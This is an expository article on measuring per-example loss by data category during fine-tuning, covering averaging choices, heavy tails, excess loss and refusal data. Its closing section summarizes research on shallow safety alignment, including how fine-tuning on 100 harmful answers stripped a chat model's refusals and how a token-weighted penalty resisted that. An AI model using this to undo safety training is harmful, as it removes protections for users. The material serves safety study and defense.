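# Per-example loss distributions by data category in alignment fine-tuning

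## What a per-example loss is and what an average can hide

A language model's per-example loss measures how badly the model predicts the text of one training example. Developers who fine-tune a model usually watch only the average loss, because a fall in it is a convenient sign that training is working. They can also keep the individual losses and compare their distributions across categories of data, such as refusals of harmful requests, casual chat, code and mathematics. This comparison matters most for small categories, which often include the examples that shape a model's values and refusals.

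### Supervised fine-tuning and its data

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, on a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, developers collect prompts, pair each with a response they want the model to imitate, and adjust the parameters further to make those responses more probable. Other models write many of the responses. For the open model Olmo 3, the developers replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with newer ones from GPT-4.1, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

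Some of the examples are alignment data, meant to shape the model's values, refusals, honesty or character. The rest are general data, which teach tasks, knowledge or ordinary instruction following. The two categories overlap, since a careful answer to a medical question may do both, but most mixtures have labels that allow a rough division. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, lists the parts of a fine-tuning set of 2.1 million examples. Of these, 302,406 come from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and 186,345 come from a set of Python problems. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, supplies 10,957, or about half a percent of the total, and one of the smallest sets has 69 examples.

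### From token loss to per-example loss

The loss of a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

token loss = −log p(token | preceding text)

With natural logarithms, a token's loss is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was 1%. The loss has no upper limit and is a special case of cross-entropy, which compares a target distribution with a predicted one. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) writes the target as a "one-hot" vector, with probability 1 on the token that occurs in the response and 0 on all others. Every term of the cross-entropy is then zero except the one for the correct token.

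The per-example loss is the mean of the token losses over the response. The prompt's tokens do not count, because the model has to answer the prompt and not to reproduce it. For a response of T tokens:

per-example loss = (1/T) × (sum of the T token losses)

A per-example loss of 0.8 means that the model gave the response's tokens a probability of about 45% each, taking the geometric mean.

Many training programs compute the loss shown on the dashboard by adding up the token losses of a whole batch and dividing by the number of tokens, so a long response counts for more than a short one. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) ranks examples by the length-normalized loss but trains on the token-weighted one. The choice particularly affects short refusals. If refusals make up 5% of the examples and are a quarter as long as the other responses, they contain only about 1.3% of the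 tokens.

### Two ways for an average to mislead

Suppose two data categories each have 1,000 examples and a mean loss of 0.8. In category A, every example has a loss close to 0.8. In category B, 950 examples have a loss of 0.4 and the other 50 have a loss of 8.4. The total for B is 380 + 420 = 800, so its mean is also 0.8, although none of its examples is close to that value. The 50 outliers are 5% of the examples but account for more than half of the loss. The model predicts most of B better than it predicts A, but gives the tokens of the outliers a typical probability of about 0.02%. Category B is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme values contribute a large share of the mean. The median or a high percentile would distinguish the two categories.

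An average over mixed categories can also hide a change in one of them. If alignment data makes up 5% of a mixture, with each example counting equally, and its mean loss doubles from 0.6 to 1.2 during training, the overall mean rises by 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. If the mean loss on general data stays at 0.80, the overall mean goes from 0.79 to 0.82, which is easy to mistake for noise. If the loss on general data instead fell from 0.80 to 0.77, it would cancel almost all of the rise.

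A category that makes up only about 5% of the training data can still matter a good deal for behavior. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) studies models that learn acceptable behavior in one setting and carry it into a setting where it is harmful. On a privacy task, the researchers added well-behaved examples from that task to 1,000 original training examples. Fifty of them, just under 5% of the total, were enough to lower the rate of misaligned answers to its level before fine-tuning. Larger amounts of general safety data did not have this effect, so the content of the added examples mattered too.

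Reporting one mean per category would reveal the doubled alignment loss, but it would not separate A from B, because they differ in the losses of individual examples. *DomainPilot* (2026) recommends category means and argues against anything finer, because a single example's loss mixes noise, difficulty and novelty, whereas averaging over thousands of tokens from one domain cancels the oddities and leaves the trend. That argument is fair if the question is whether a category is improving.

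An average can also hide abrupt drops in loss during training, because many drops at different times add up to a smooth curve. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples by the shape of their individual loss curves. The groups corresponded to digit positions, which the average curve did not reveal. They found the skill of carrying a digit only when they also split each example's loss change into separate directions of parameter movement. A per-example loss can hide such changes too, because it is itself an average over tokens and skills.

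### The gradient norm

Loss measures how poorly the model predicts an example. How strongly the example changes the model is a separate quantity, usually measured by the gradient norm. The gradient is the vector of the loss's slopes with respect to all the parameters, and simple gradient descent moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. The norm is the length of this vector, so it is proportional to the size of the update that the example would produce on its own.

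For a single token, the link between the loss and the norm of its gradient can be written down exactly. Before producing probabilities, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The gradient of the token loss with respect to the logits is the predicted distribution minus a vector that has 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. If the vocabulary had three tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the first were correct, the gradient would be (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1). For a vocabulary of any size, the correct token's entry is −(1 − p), where p is its probability, and the other entries are positive and add up to 1 − p. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives from this that the norm always lies between roughly 1 − p and √2 × (1 − p). A less probable token has both a higher loss and a larger 1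 − p, so the loss and the norm tend to rise together.

In experiments, examples with higher loss often have larger gradients. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, in a small classifier, examples on which human annotators disagreed had higher losses during training than those on which they agreed. Their median gradient norm was also about 3.9 times as large (52.7 against 13.7). *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (Katharopoulos and Fleuret, 2017) proposed choosing training examples by loss instead of gradient norm, because loss takes less computation to obtain. On handwritten digit recognition, choosing by gradient norm took more than 100 times as long as choosing by loss and worked slightly worse.

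The agreement has limits, some of which follow from the same formula. Loss has no upper bound, but 1 − p cannot exceed 1, so a token's logit gradient barely changes when its loss rises from 5 to 10. The outliers in category B have 21 times the loss of their neighbors, but if the tokens within each response are about equally probable, the outliers' 1 − p is only three times as large.

Tokens with the same loss can also differ in how the model distributes the remaining probability. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang et al., 2026) argues that a training token produces an especially large gradient when the model puts nearly all its probability on one other token, and a smaller gradient when the model spreads its probability widely. For tokens with the same loss, this can change the size of the gradient at the logits by a factor of at most √2. Any larger difference must come from the Jacobian,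 which describes how much each logit changes with each parameter. *ProFit* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) proves that the size of the parameter gradient is at least a constant times 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, but the proof assumes that the Jacobian never shrinks any direction to zero. Because the Jacobian depends on the context, two equally improbable tokens may still produce updates of quite different sizes.

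Response length complicates the use of gradient norms in practice. Token gradients are vectors and can cancel when averaged, unlike token losses, which are never negative. *LESS* (2024) found that longer responses have smaller gradient norms and suggests that token-level noise averages out over a long response. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) found that the norm falls roughly as one over the logarithm of the length, and attributes this to long responses containing more tokens of little importance. Under either explanation, ranking examples by raw gradient norm partly ranks them by how short they are. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, encountered this problem when scoring harmless-looking examples for the damage they do to a model's safety. Short responses scored high but did not always do more damage, so the researchers rescaled the updates to remove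 the effect of length.

*Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) argues that an example with a moderate gradient can be very destructive if its update directly opposes what the model already knows. The paper's score relies on the direction of the update, which neither loss nor gradient norm measures.

Both measures also describe the model at only one moment. Once the model has learned a fact, the tokens that state it have a probability near 1, and their loss and gradient fall to almost zero. A low loss at the end of training is therefore not evidence that an example had little effect. Yu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to trace a model's answers back to the training documents responsible, because the tokens that mattered contributed almost nothing to the ordinary gradient.

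### What it takes to show that a tail matters

Someone who finds a group of very high losses might make any of three claims. The weakest is that the distribution has a heavy tail. A stronger claim is that the tail correlates with a later outcome, such as accuracy or the refusal rate. The strongest is the causal claim that removing the tail and retraining would change the outcome.

The losses alone are enough to establish a heavy tail. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports a heavy tail for models fine-tuned on long written-out reasoning. About 55% of tokens had a loss below 0.1 before training and about 75% did afterwards, while a minority stayed high. However, these are token losses, and averaging them over a long response evens out much of the spread, so a heavy tail among tokens does not guarantee one among examples.

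In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) taught a small model 120 invented facts and tested it on 1,200 newly phrased questions about them. Between the fourth and twelfth passes through the data, mean test loss rose by 60%, from 0.216 to 0.346, but accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 84.8%. Over all twelve passes, the correlation with the failure rate was just 0.27 for mean loss, compared with 0.84 for median loss. Most of the highest losses came from fill-in-the-blank phrasings, where the model gave a question mark a higher probability than the answer, although it stated the same facts correctly when asked in other ways. Twelve checkpoints from one run are weak evidence for a correlation, but they do show that a growing tail of high losses need not mean a comparable loss of ability.

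Even a solid correlation between high loss and bad behavior would not show that the loss causes the behavior. Both may have a common cause, such as an unusual format, in which case changing the losses would not change the behavior. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) presents a method for controlling the loss of each training example and lists cases where it failed. In some settings, the method changed the distribution of training losses but left test losses about the same. In others, the distribution shifted without the desired effect on accuracy.

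The direct test of a causal claim is to remove the suspect examples, retrain from the same starting point and compare the result with the original run. Removing an equal number of examples at random shows how much of the change comes from having less data, and repeating the runs with different random seeds shows how much is chance. *DATE-LM* (2025) uses a version of this test on false facts planted in the training data. It removes the ten top-ranked examples for each entity and checks how often the retrained model still repeats the falsehood. In a similar test averaged over eight seeds, Yu and colleagues found that removing the examples one established method ranked highest lowered factual accuracy by 8%. After they corrected the method for the vanishing gradients of well-learned tokens, the drop was 40%.

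The test requires a separate training run for every candidate set. Most methods avoid this by scoring examples one at a time and taking the highest-scoring ones. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that this ignores interactions: two near-duplicates may each look dispensable because the other is still there. Scores that take less compute can also fail to find the responsible examples. In one comparison in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), ranking by gradient norm scored 0.118, hardly better than the 0.105 for a random order.

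A few experiments have applied the causal test to high-loss material itself, mostly at the level of tokens. Diao and colleagues trained without the tokens to which the model gave low probability while putting nearly all its probability on another token, and the usual decline on general benchmarks almost disappeared. Liu and colleagues left out all low-probability tokens. This raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 41.4 with ordinary fine-tuning to 52.3, but the gain for Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.3 points. Malladi and colleagues did nearly the reverse, skipping the examples whose loss had already fallen the most and continuing to train on the rest. On one coding benchmark, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 74.7% to 78.8%, while the share solved in a single attempt fell from 53.0% to 51.4%. Whether a high-loss tail is harmful thus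 depends on the model, the contents of the tail and the outcome measured after retraining.

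## How to record losses by data category and summarize them

To compare loss distributions across data categories, developers need a loss for every example from the same version of the model. The training program scores each batch with the parameters the model has at that step, so its losses come from different versions. Developers therefore run separate scoring passes before training and at fixed points during it, then reduce the results to a few statistics per category. The same losses can give quite different averages depending on how developers compute them, and the mean and the median can favor different versions of the model.

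### The procedure

The record for each example starts with an identifier, a category label and the number of tokens in the response. Labels usually come from the source dataset, so they are rough. A collection of chatbot conversations may contain refusals, for example, and a developer who cares about refusals may have to search every source for them. Before training, the developer also holds out a random sample of every category. Small categories need a larger held-out share, because 5% of a set of 69 examples, like the one in the *Alignment Pretraining* mixture, is only three or four examples.

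Separate held-out slices are useful because loss can fall in one category while rising in another. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark that measures loss separately on many domains of text, found that further pretraining sometimes worsened a model's fit to one domain while improving its fit to another. In one case, the reason may have been a content filter that blocked terms common in discussions of dating and sexuality.

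Next, before fine-tuning, the developer runs the model on every training and held-out example to get baseline losses. For each example, the developer stores the sum of the token losses and the token count, which are enough to compute any of the averages below. The developer repeats the scoring, with dropout off, on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Dropout disables a random part of the network at each training step, so leaving it on would give the same example a different loss each time.

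Checkpoints need to be close together early in the run. *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) saved one every 0.2 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. For a Mistral model trained on a set of science questions, the median training loss had fallen by 93.7% by the first checkpoint. Scoring takes only a forward pass, which is roughly a third of the computation of a training step, so scoring the whole training set six times takes about as much computation as two more epochs. With a large mixture, a developer can score every example in the small categories and a few thousand random examples from each of the others.

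A mismatched tokenizer or a faulty loss mask, the setting that determines which tokens count toward the loss, can make the losses meaningless. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that with either mistake, the loss may fall while the model learns nothing useful. It recommends also tracking token accuracy, the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction is correct. In a healthy run it describes, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 over 313 steps and token accuracy rose from 75.4% to 93.3%.

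The other mistake is to count padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a fixed length. A model soon learns to predict these tokens almost perfectly, so counting them lowers the average loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) includes padding in its losses and notes that, if padding fills a share p of the positions, the reported loss is about (1 − p) times the loss on real tokens. It therefore advises against comparing these losses across datasets. In a fine-tuning mixture, refusals with 80% padding and a loss of 0.9 on real tokens would have a reported loss of about 0.18.

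### Why losses logged during training are not comparable

A training program usually computes the logged loss just before each update, so an example in the tenth batch and one in the three-thousandth get their losses from different versions of the model. The earlier example will tend to have the higher loss even if both are equally hard. Keras, a library for training neural networks, displays a training loss averaged over an epoch in which the model kept improving. Its documentation gives this as one reason why the displayed loss can be higher than the test loss. Another reason is that dropout is on during training and off during testing.

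The logged training loss also varies with the contents of the batches. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small language model pretrained on 400 billion tokens without repeating a document. Between 150 and 250 billion tokens, the smoothed training loss rose from 2.56 to 2.66, while the loss on a fixed held-out set fell from 2.65 to 2.61. The paper attributes the rise to variation in the data mix and uses the training curve only to check that the run is stable.

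Fine-tuning often repeats the data, which adds a further problem. In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice science questions for three epochs and saw a staircase-shaped loss curve. The training loss dropped suddenly from 0.8 to 0.5 at the end of the first epoch and from 0.5 to under 0.2 at the end of the second, with little improvement in between. They suspected a bug at first, but other developers had seen the same shape with different training code. Howard and Whitaker's explanation is that the model memorizes many examples after seeing them once, so the loss drops as soon as those examples repeat.

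The evidence for this explanation is fairly good. Howard and Whitaker trained a model for two epochs without reshuffling the data, raising and lowering the learning rate (the size of the update steps) within each epoch. In the second epoch, the loss was lowest on batches the model had first seen at a high learning rate and rose again on those it had first seen at a low one. A companion article, Weights & Biases' *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?*, compared three epochs on 5,000 examples with one epoch on 15,000. The loss dropped suddenly only when the data repeated. The article notes that a learning rate that declines steadily to zero can smooth out these drops, so a model may have memorized examples even if its loss curve doesn't show them. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025) reports the same sudden drops, with validation loss rising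 after them.

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Forking*, using small models with an added lookup table of short token sequences, which makes the staircase much steeper. From the start of the second epoch, they stopped training on the tokens that followed a random 2% of three-token sequences. For those sequences, the gap between held-out and training loss grew by 0.007 during the epoch, compared with 1.018 when they trained on everything. The gap therefore came from repeated training on the same continuations. The same models without the table had only a small gap, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

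The staircase complicates comparisons between categories, because a logged loss partly reflects how often, how recently and at what learning rate the model has seen an example. If a developer repeats the refusals four times per epoch to make up for their small number, the logged loss on refusals will fall faster than the loss on chat data, whether or not the model has become better at refusing. Scoring the held-out slices at the same checkpoint avoids this problem.

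### Averaging by token or by example

Suppose a category contains a 20-token refusal with a loss of 0.2 and an 800-token answer with a loss of 0.5. Averaging over all 820 tokens gives 0.49, and averaging over the two examples gives 0.35. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) covers both cases with one formula, in which an example with n response tokens has a weight proportional to n raised to the power α:

category loss = sum of (n^α × per-example loss) / sum of n^α

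An α of 1 gives the token average, and an α of 0 gives the example average. The developers use ½ for training on their longest texts, which limits the influence of very long examples without giving short ones equal weight. For the refusal and the answer, an α of ½ gives 0.46.

The training objective involves the same choice, which visibly affects the finished model. NVIDIA found that fine-tuning in a single stage markedly weakened the model on tasks with long inputs and short outputs (*Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026). It restored the lost performance by adding a second stage that averages the loss within each conversation before averaging across conversations. Refusals are also short outputs, but NVIDIA does not report the effect on them.

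Some training programs use neither average exactly. If a program averages the loss over the tokens in each batch, a token in a batch of 2,000 response tokens has four times the weight of a token in a batch of 8,000. The mean of the logged batch losses then depends partly on how the program grouped the examples. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) examines this unequal weighting in speech models.

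The example average is the natural choice for finding unusual examples, but it makes short responses more likely to have extreme losses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a response in which one token has a loss of 10 and the rest have a loss of 1. The mean is 2.8 if the response has five tokens and 1.9 if it has ten. With 800 tokens, it would be 1.01.

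When an example's loss is the mean of its token losses, chance alone gives short responses a longer upper tail. If token losses were independent, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the per-example loss for a response of T tokens would have a standard deviation of 1/√T, which is 0.22 for 20 tokens and 0.035 for 800. Under a normal approximation, the 95th percentile would be about 0.87 for the short responses and 0.56 for the long ones, even though the model predicts both equally well. Real token losses are neither independent nor normally distributed, so these figures only show the direction and rough size of the effect. Comparing refusals with other responses of similar length removes most of the effect.

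Averages over long responses can also mislead. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* compared reasoning texts written by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Tokens where the reasoning took a new turn had similar losses in both sets, but the DeepSeek-R1 texts had a lower average loss because they contained more routine, easily predicted tokens, such as those in simple sums.

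### Excess loss

Some text is hard to predict however well a model has learned. A poem has many acceptable next words, and a standard refusal has few, so comparing their raw losses mostly reveals what kind of text they are. Excess loss corrects for this by subtracting the loss that a fixed reference model gives the same example:

excess loss = loss under the model being trained − loss under the reference model

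The simplest reference is the model before fine-tuning, whose losses the developer already has. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss on a refusal from 0.9 to 0.2 and on a poem from 2.4 to 2.3, but raises the loss on a mathematics answer from 0.4 to 0.7. The poem has the highest raw loss. Subtracting the reference losses gives excess losses of −0.7, −0.1 and +0.3, so the mathematics answer now ranks highest, because it is the only one the model predicts less well than before.

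*Rho-1* (2024) applies the same subtraction to single tokens but trains the reference model on carefully chosen, high-quality text. A positive value means that the model has become worse at predicting the example if the reference is the untrained model, but that it could still improve if the reference is better trained. *ssToken* (2025) uses the second interpretation, and selection methods use positive values to find where the model can improve. A plot of excess loss is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the reference model.

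The two models should also share a tokenizer, since otherwise they divide the text into different tokens. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) points out that the trained model may assign a text a higher probability than the reference does either because it has learned patterns that apply to other texts too or because it has become familiar with that particular text. Held-out slices help distinguish these cases. If the loss on held-out refusals has fallen as much as the loss on the training refusals, the model has learned something that carries over to new ones.

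### Percentiles and tests for a heavy tail

The median and 95th percentile together give a reasonable first description of a category's losses. The median is quite stable because it depends on the middle of the distribution, while the 95th percentile depends on the few examples near the top. In a category of 200 examples, only ten losses lie above the 95th percentile.

A 95th percentile measured from 200 examples is imprecise because only about ten examples lie above it. In repeated samples of 200 from the same source, the number above the source's true 95th percentile would have a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3, and would usually lie between 4 and 16. The measured 95th percentile may thus correspond to anything from the 92nd to the 98th percentile of the source. With 2,000 examples, the range narrows to between the 94th and the 96th. For a held-out slice of 20 refusals,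 the 95th percentile is little more than the loss of the worst example, so it is better to read the worst few examples than to compute a statistic.

One simple measure of how heavy the tail is is the share of the total loss that comes from the 5% of examples with the highest losses. If all losses were equal, the share would be 5%, and for an exponential distribution it would be about 20%. In category B of the previous section, it was 52%.

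A survival plot shows the whole tail by giving, for each loss x on the horizontal axis, the share of examples with a loss of at least x. The vertical axis is usually logarithmic, which makes an exponential tail a straight line and a heavier tail curve above it. In statistics, "heavy-tailed" usually means that the tail declines more slowly than an exponential, which is stricter than the everyday meaning that a few values dominate the mean. Category B is heavy-tailed only in the everyday sense, because its losses stop at 8.4.

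Survival plots are also useful for comparing a model before and after training. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) uses them to plot held-out risk scores, each based on the log-probability of a bad output, such as a leaked password. In one test, fine-tuning lowered the median log-probability of a leak by 14.5, so it had shifted the scores for typical prompts as well as the riskiest ones. In another test, the risk was higher after fine-tuning for 12 of 2,300 prompts that could elicit offensive words.

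For a numerical estimate, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, describe how to fit a power law, in which the probability density of a loss x is proportional to x to the power −α. A smaller α means a heavier tail. With n losses above a chosen threshold, the estimate is:

α = 1 + n / (sum of ln(loss / threshold) over those n losses)

This is equivalent to the Hill estimator of the tail index, and its standard error is about (α − 1)/√n. With ten losses and an estimate of 2.5, the standard error is almost 0.5, so the plausible range runs from about 1.5, where the distribution has no finite mean, to about 3.5, where it has a finite variance. With 1,000 losses, the standard error would be 0.05.

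A power law forms a straight line on a survival plot with two logarithmic axes, but other distributions can look similar over a limited range, so a straight-looking line is weak evidence. Fitting the line by eye or by least squares is also unreliable. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values with a true α of 2.5, and a least-squares fit to an ordinary histogram gave 1.39, whereas the formula above gave 2.50. They recommend testing whether a power law is plausible and then comparing it with alternatives such as the log-normal and exponential distributions. Few alignment categories have enough examples for these tests, so most summaries will have to rely on the top-5% share and a survival plot.

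### When the mean and the median disagree

Guo and colleagues compared these statistics with the performance of a model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in the fact-learning experiment described earlier. They had written 30 question-and-answer pairs for each invented fact, 20 for training the model and 10 for testing it. They computed the loss only on the tokens of the correct answer.

The percentiles show that the rise in mean loss came from high-loss tokens. Between the fifth and twelfth epochs, the median token loss stayed at about 0.0001, while the 95th percentile rose from 1.01 to 1.49. Across all twelve epochs, the 90th and 95th percentiles tracked the failure rate almost as well as the median did, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the median. The 99th percentile, with a correlation of −0.09, tracked the failure rate even less well than the mean did.

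The median's high correlation with the failure rate overstates how well it tracks failures, because it includes the first epochs, when the model was still learning the facts and both measures fell together. Later, the median kept falling while failures rose slightly. The checkpoint with the lowest median was the twelfth epoch, while the mean and the 95th percentile were both lowest at the fourth, which was the most accurate. The mean did rise with failures in the later epochs, but it greatly exaggerated the damage.

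The growing tail was thus largely a false alarm, but loss was still somewhat related to errors. In every epoch that Guo and colleagues checked, the questions the model got wrong had about 2.6 times the mean loss of those it got right. Between the fourth and twelfth epochs, however, mean loss rose in both groups, from 0.202 to 0.322 for correct answers and from 0.541 to 0.823 for wrong ones.

These percentiles are computed over held-out tokens, and percentiles over training examples can be very different. Suppose every answer has four tokens, and the first token has a loss of 6 in one answer out of ten. All other losses are near zero. Only 2.5% of the tokens have a high loss, so the 95th percentile over tokens is near zero. The 95th percentile over examples is 1.5, because a tenth of the answers have that mean loss. A developer who applies the result to per-example losses needs to test it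 again.

To detect such disagreements without running a benchmark, Guo and colleagues propose measuring concordance, the fraction of checkpoint pairs that the chosen statistics rank in the same order. The mean and median ranked only 12 of the 66 pairs from twelve epochs (18%) in the same order. Two unrelated rankings would match on about half.

In their other experiment, they deliberately changed the tail. They trained a small model on simple children's stories and used it as the teacher for students of the same size. This technique is called distillation, and in it a student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. They trained some students on the probabilities of the whole vocabulary and others on only those of the 40, 15 or 5 most likely tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated 200 story continuations from each model on a scale from 1 to 5.

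| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, whole vocabulary | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The student with the highest mean loss had the lowest median loss and the highest rating. Among 15 checkpoints of the distillation teacher and its students, the median loss had a correlation of −0.94 with the rating, and the mean loss had a correlation of −0.22. Among 18 checkpoints from ordinary training, both correlations were −0.98. The concordance between the mean and median was 0.96 in ordinary training and 0.51 in the distillation group. The mean loss is therefore a good indicator of the rating as long as the whole loss distribution shifts together.

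The ratings are a limited test of the tail. All of them are near 2 out of 5, and the top-5 student's lead over the teacher is within the margin of error. The models also chose each token of their continuations from only the 40 most likely, so the judge saw little of what the students had failed to learn about rare tokens. Guo and colleagues prefer the mean when rare tokens matter, and recommend reporting it with the median and the 95th percentile. For refusals, the rare cases may well be the important ones, because a model that complies with one dangerous request in fifty has a serious fault that the median loss doesn't reveal.

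In other fine-tuning experiments, held-out loss has also risen without a matching drop in ability. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), test perplexity (the exponential of the mean loss) rose to 16 after 20 epochs, but accuracy stayed above 70%. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), repeating long reasoning texts for many epochs raised validation loss substantially but improved the model's results. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) followed three runs whose held-out loss was lowest near step 600 and then rose. In two of them, accuracy on agent tasks was still climbing at step 1,396.

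Rising loss can also accompany a real decline in performance. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) trained a model on a limited set of mathematical data for up to 180 epochs. Loss on easily predicted tokens stayed near zero, while loss on uncertain ones fell at first and then rose significantly, much as in the experiment with invented facts. Accuracy peaked at around 50 epochs and then declined sharply. Guo and colleagues stopped after 12 epochs, so their result does not rule out a similar decline later. A rule for when to stop training on a category must therefore include a test of the model's behavior.

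## How alignment data differs from general data under the same loss

Refusals, safety demonstrations and documents about a model's character probably have different loss distributions from chat, code and mathematics, but length, stock phrases and authorship could explain much of the difference. No published study appears to report per-example loss distributions by category for a whole alignment mixture. Indirect evidence, mostly from refusals, suggests that safety training often changes mainly the first few tokens of a response, which barely affects the mean loss when the response is long.

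### Partial evidence on the distributions

*Every Sample Counts* comes closest to a comparison by category. It plots the length-adjusted probability that Llama-2-7B gives to refusals after several kinds of safety training, separately for safe and unsafe prompts. Safe-DPO, which trains on preference pairs, produced heavy tails on the test set for both preferred and rejected responses. A method that constrained only the average made refusals of unsafe prompts more probable but also spread their probabilities more widely. The training method can thus change a category's tail even when its data stays the same. The plots do not include code, mathematics or ordinary chat.

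Combining losses from separate experiments would not fill the gap. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) plots training loss for two fine-tuning mixtures on separate scales because the mixtures differ in their examples and target distributions.

Authorship also complicates comparisons between categories. As the previous section described, reasoning texts by two models can differ in average loss. If one model wrote a developer's refusals and another wrote the code answers, a difference in loss between the two categories may come partly from the difference in authors. The author also affects what a model learns. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), answers from a model close to the one in training sometimes worked better than answers from a stronger model, and a mixture of the two worked best.

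### Why the first tokens matter

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) measured how much alignment changes a model's predictions at each position. Chat models answered 1,000 queries, always choosing the most probable token. The study then checked how highly the base model, the version before alignment, ranked each chosen token. For Llama-2, the base model ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly style words, such as "However" and "Thank", or parts of refusals and disclaimers. The differences shrank as the answer went on.

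The base model's uncertainty is a good predictor of where alignment changes its token ranking. *Nudging* (2024) found that the base model's top token had a probability below one half at only 11% of positions, but that these included more than 80% of the positions where alignment had changed the ranking substantially.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) applied a similar analysis to safety in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training therefore only had to make the model start a refusal, because the base model could already continue one.

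They also compared the aligned and base models on 330 harmful answers using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The divergence was much higher on the first few tokens than on later ones, where the aligned model predicted the rest of the harmful answer much as the base model did.

To test whether the first tokens mattered causally, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful answers. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 88.9%. A training objective that strongly penalized changes to the first five tokens, and only weakly penalized changes to the rest, kept the share at 4.6%. When the weak penalty applied to every token, the share was 86.2%. The protection depended on raising the learning rate gradually at the start; without this, the share was 29.1%. The contrast between the two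 penalties is still good evidence that the first tokens matter for this attack.

### A worked example

One of the refusals that Qi and colleagues quote is 325 tokens long. Suppose that, before safety training, each of its first five tokens has a loss of 3 and each of the other 320 has a loss of 0.6. Training then lowers the loss of the first five to 0.1 and leaves the rest unchanged:

mean before = (5 × 3 + 320 × 0.6) / 325 = 0.637

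mean after = (5 × 0.1 + 320 × 0.6) / 325 = 0.592

The probability of the opening rises from about one in three million to 61%, a large change in behavior, but the mean loss falls by only 0.045. If later fine-tuning undid the change, the mean loss would rise by the same amount, which is easy to overlook.

For a 20-token refusal with the same token losses, the mean would fall from 1.2 to 0.475, about 16 times the drop for the long refusal, even though the model has learned the same opening. Length would distort a comparison between short refusals and long code answers in the same way. Recording the mean loss of the first five tokens separately from the rest avoids this problem and needs no extra scoring passes.

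### What later work confirmed and revised

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the concentration. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that two base models gave each next token. For both kinds of response, the probability rose sharply after the first positions and then leveled off. They prove that if the probability of the correct token exceeds 1 − ε, the gradient of the model's predicted distribution is at most a constant times √(2ε). When ε is 0.01, √(2ε) is about 0.14, so training on later tokens would change the model little.

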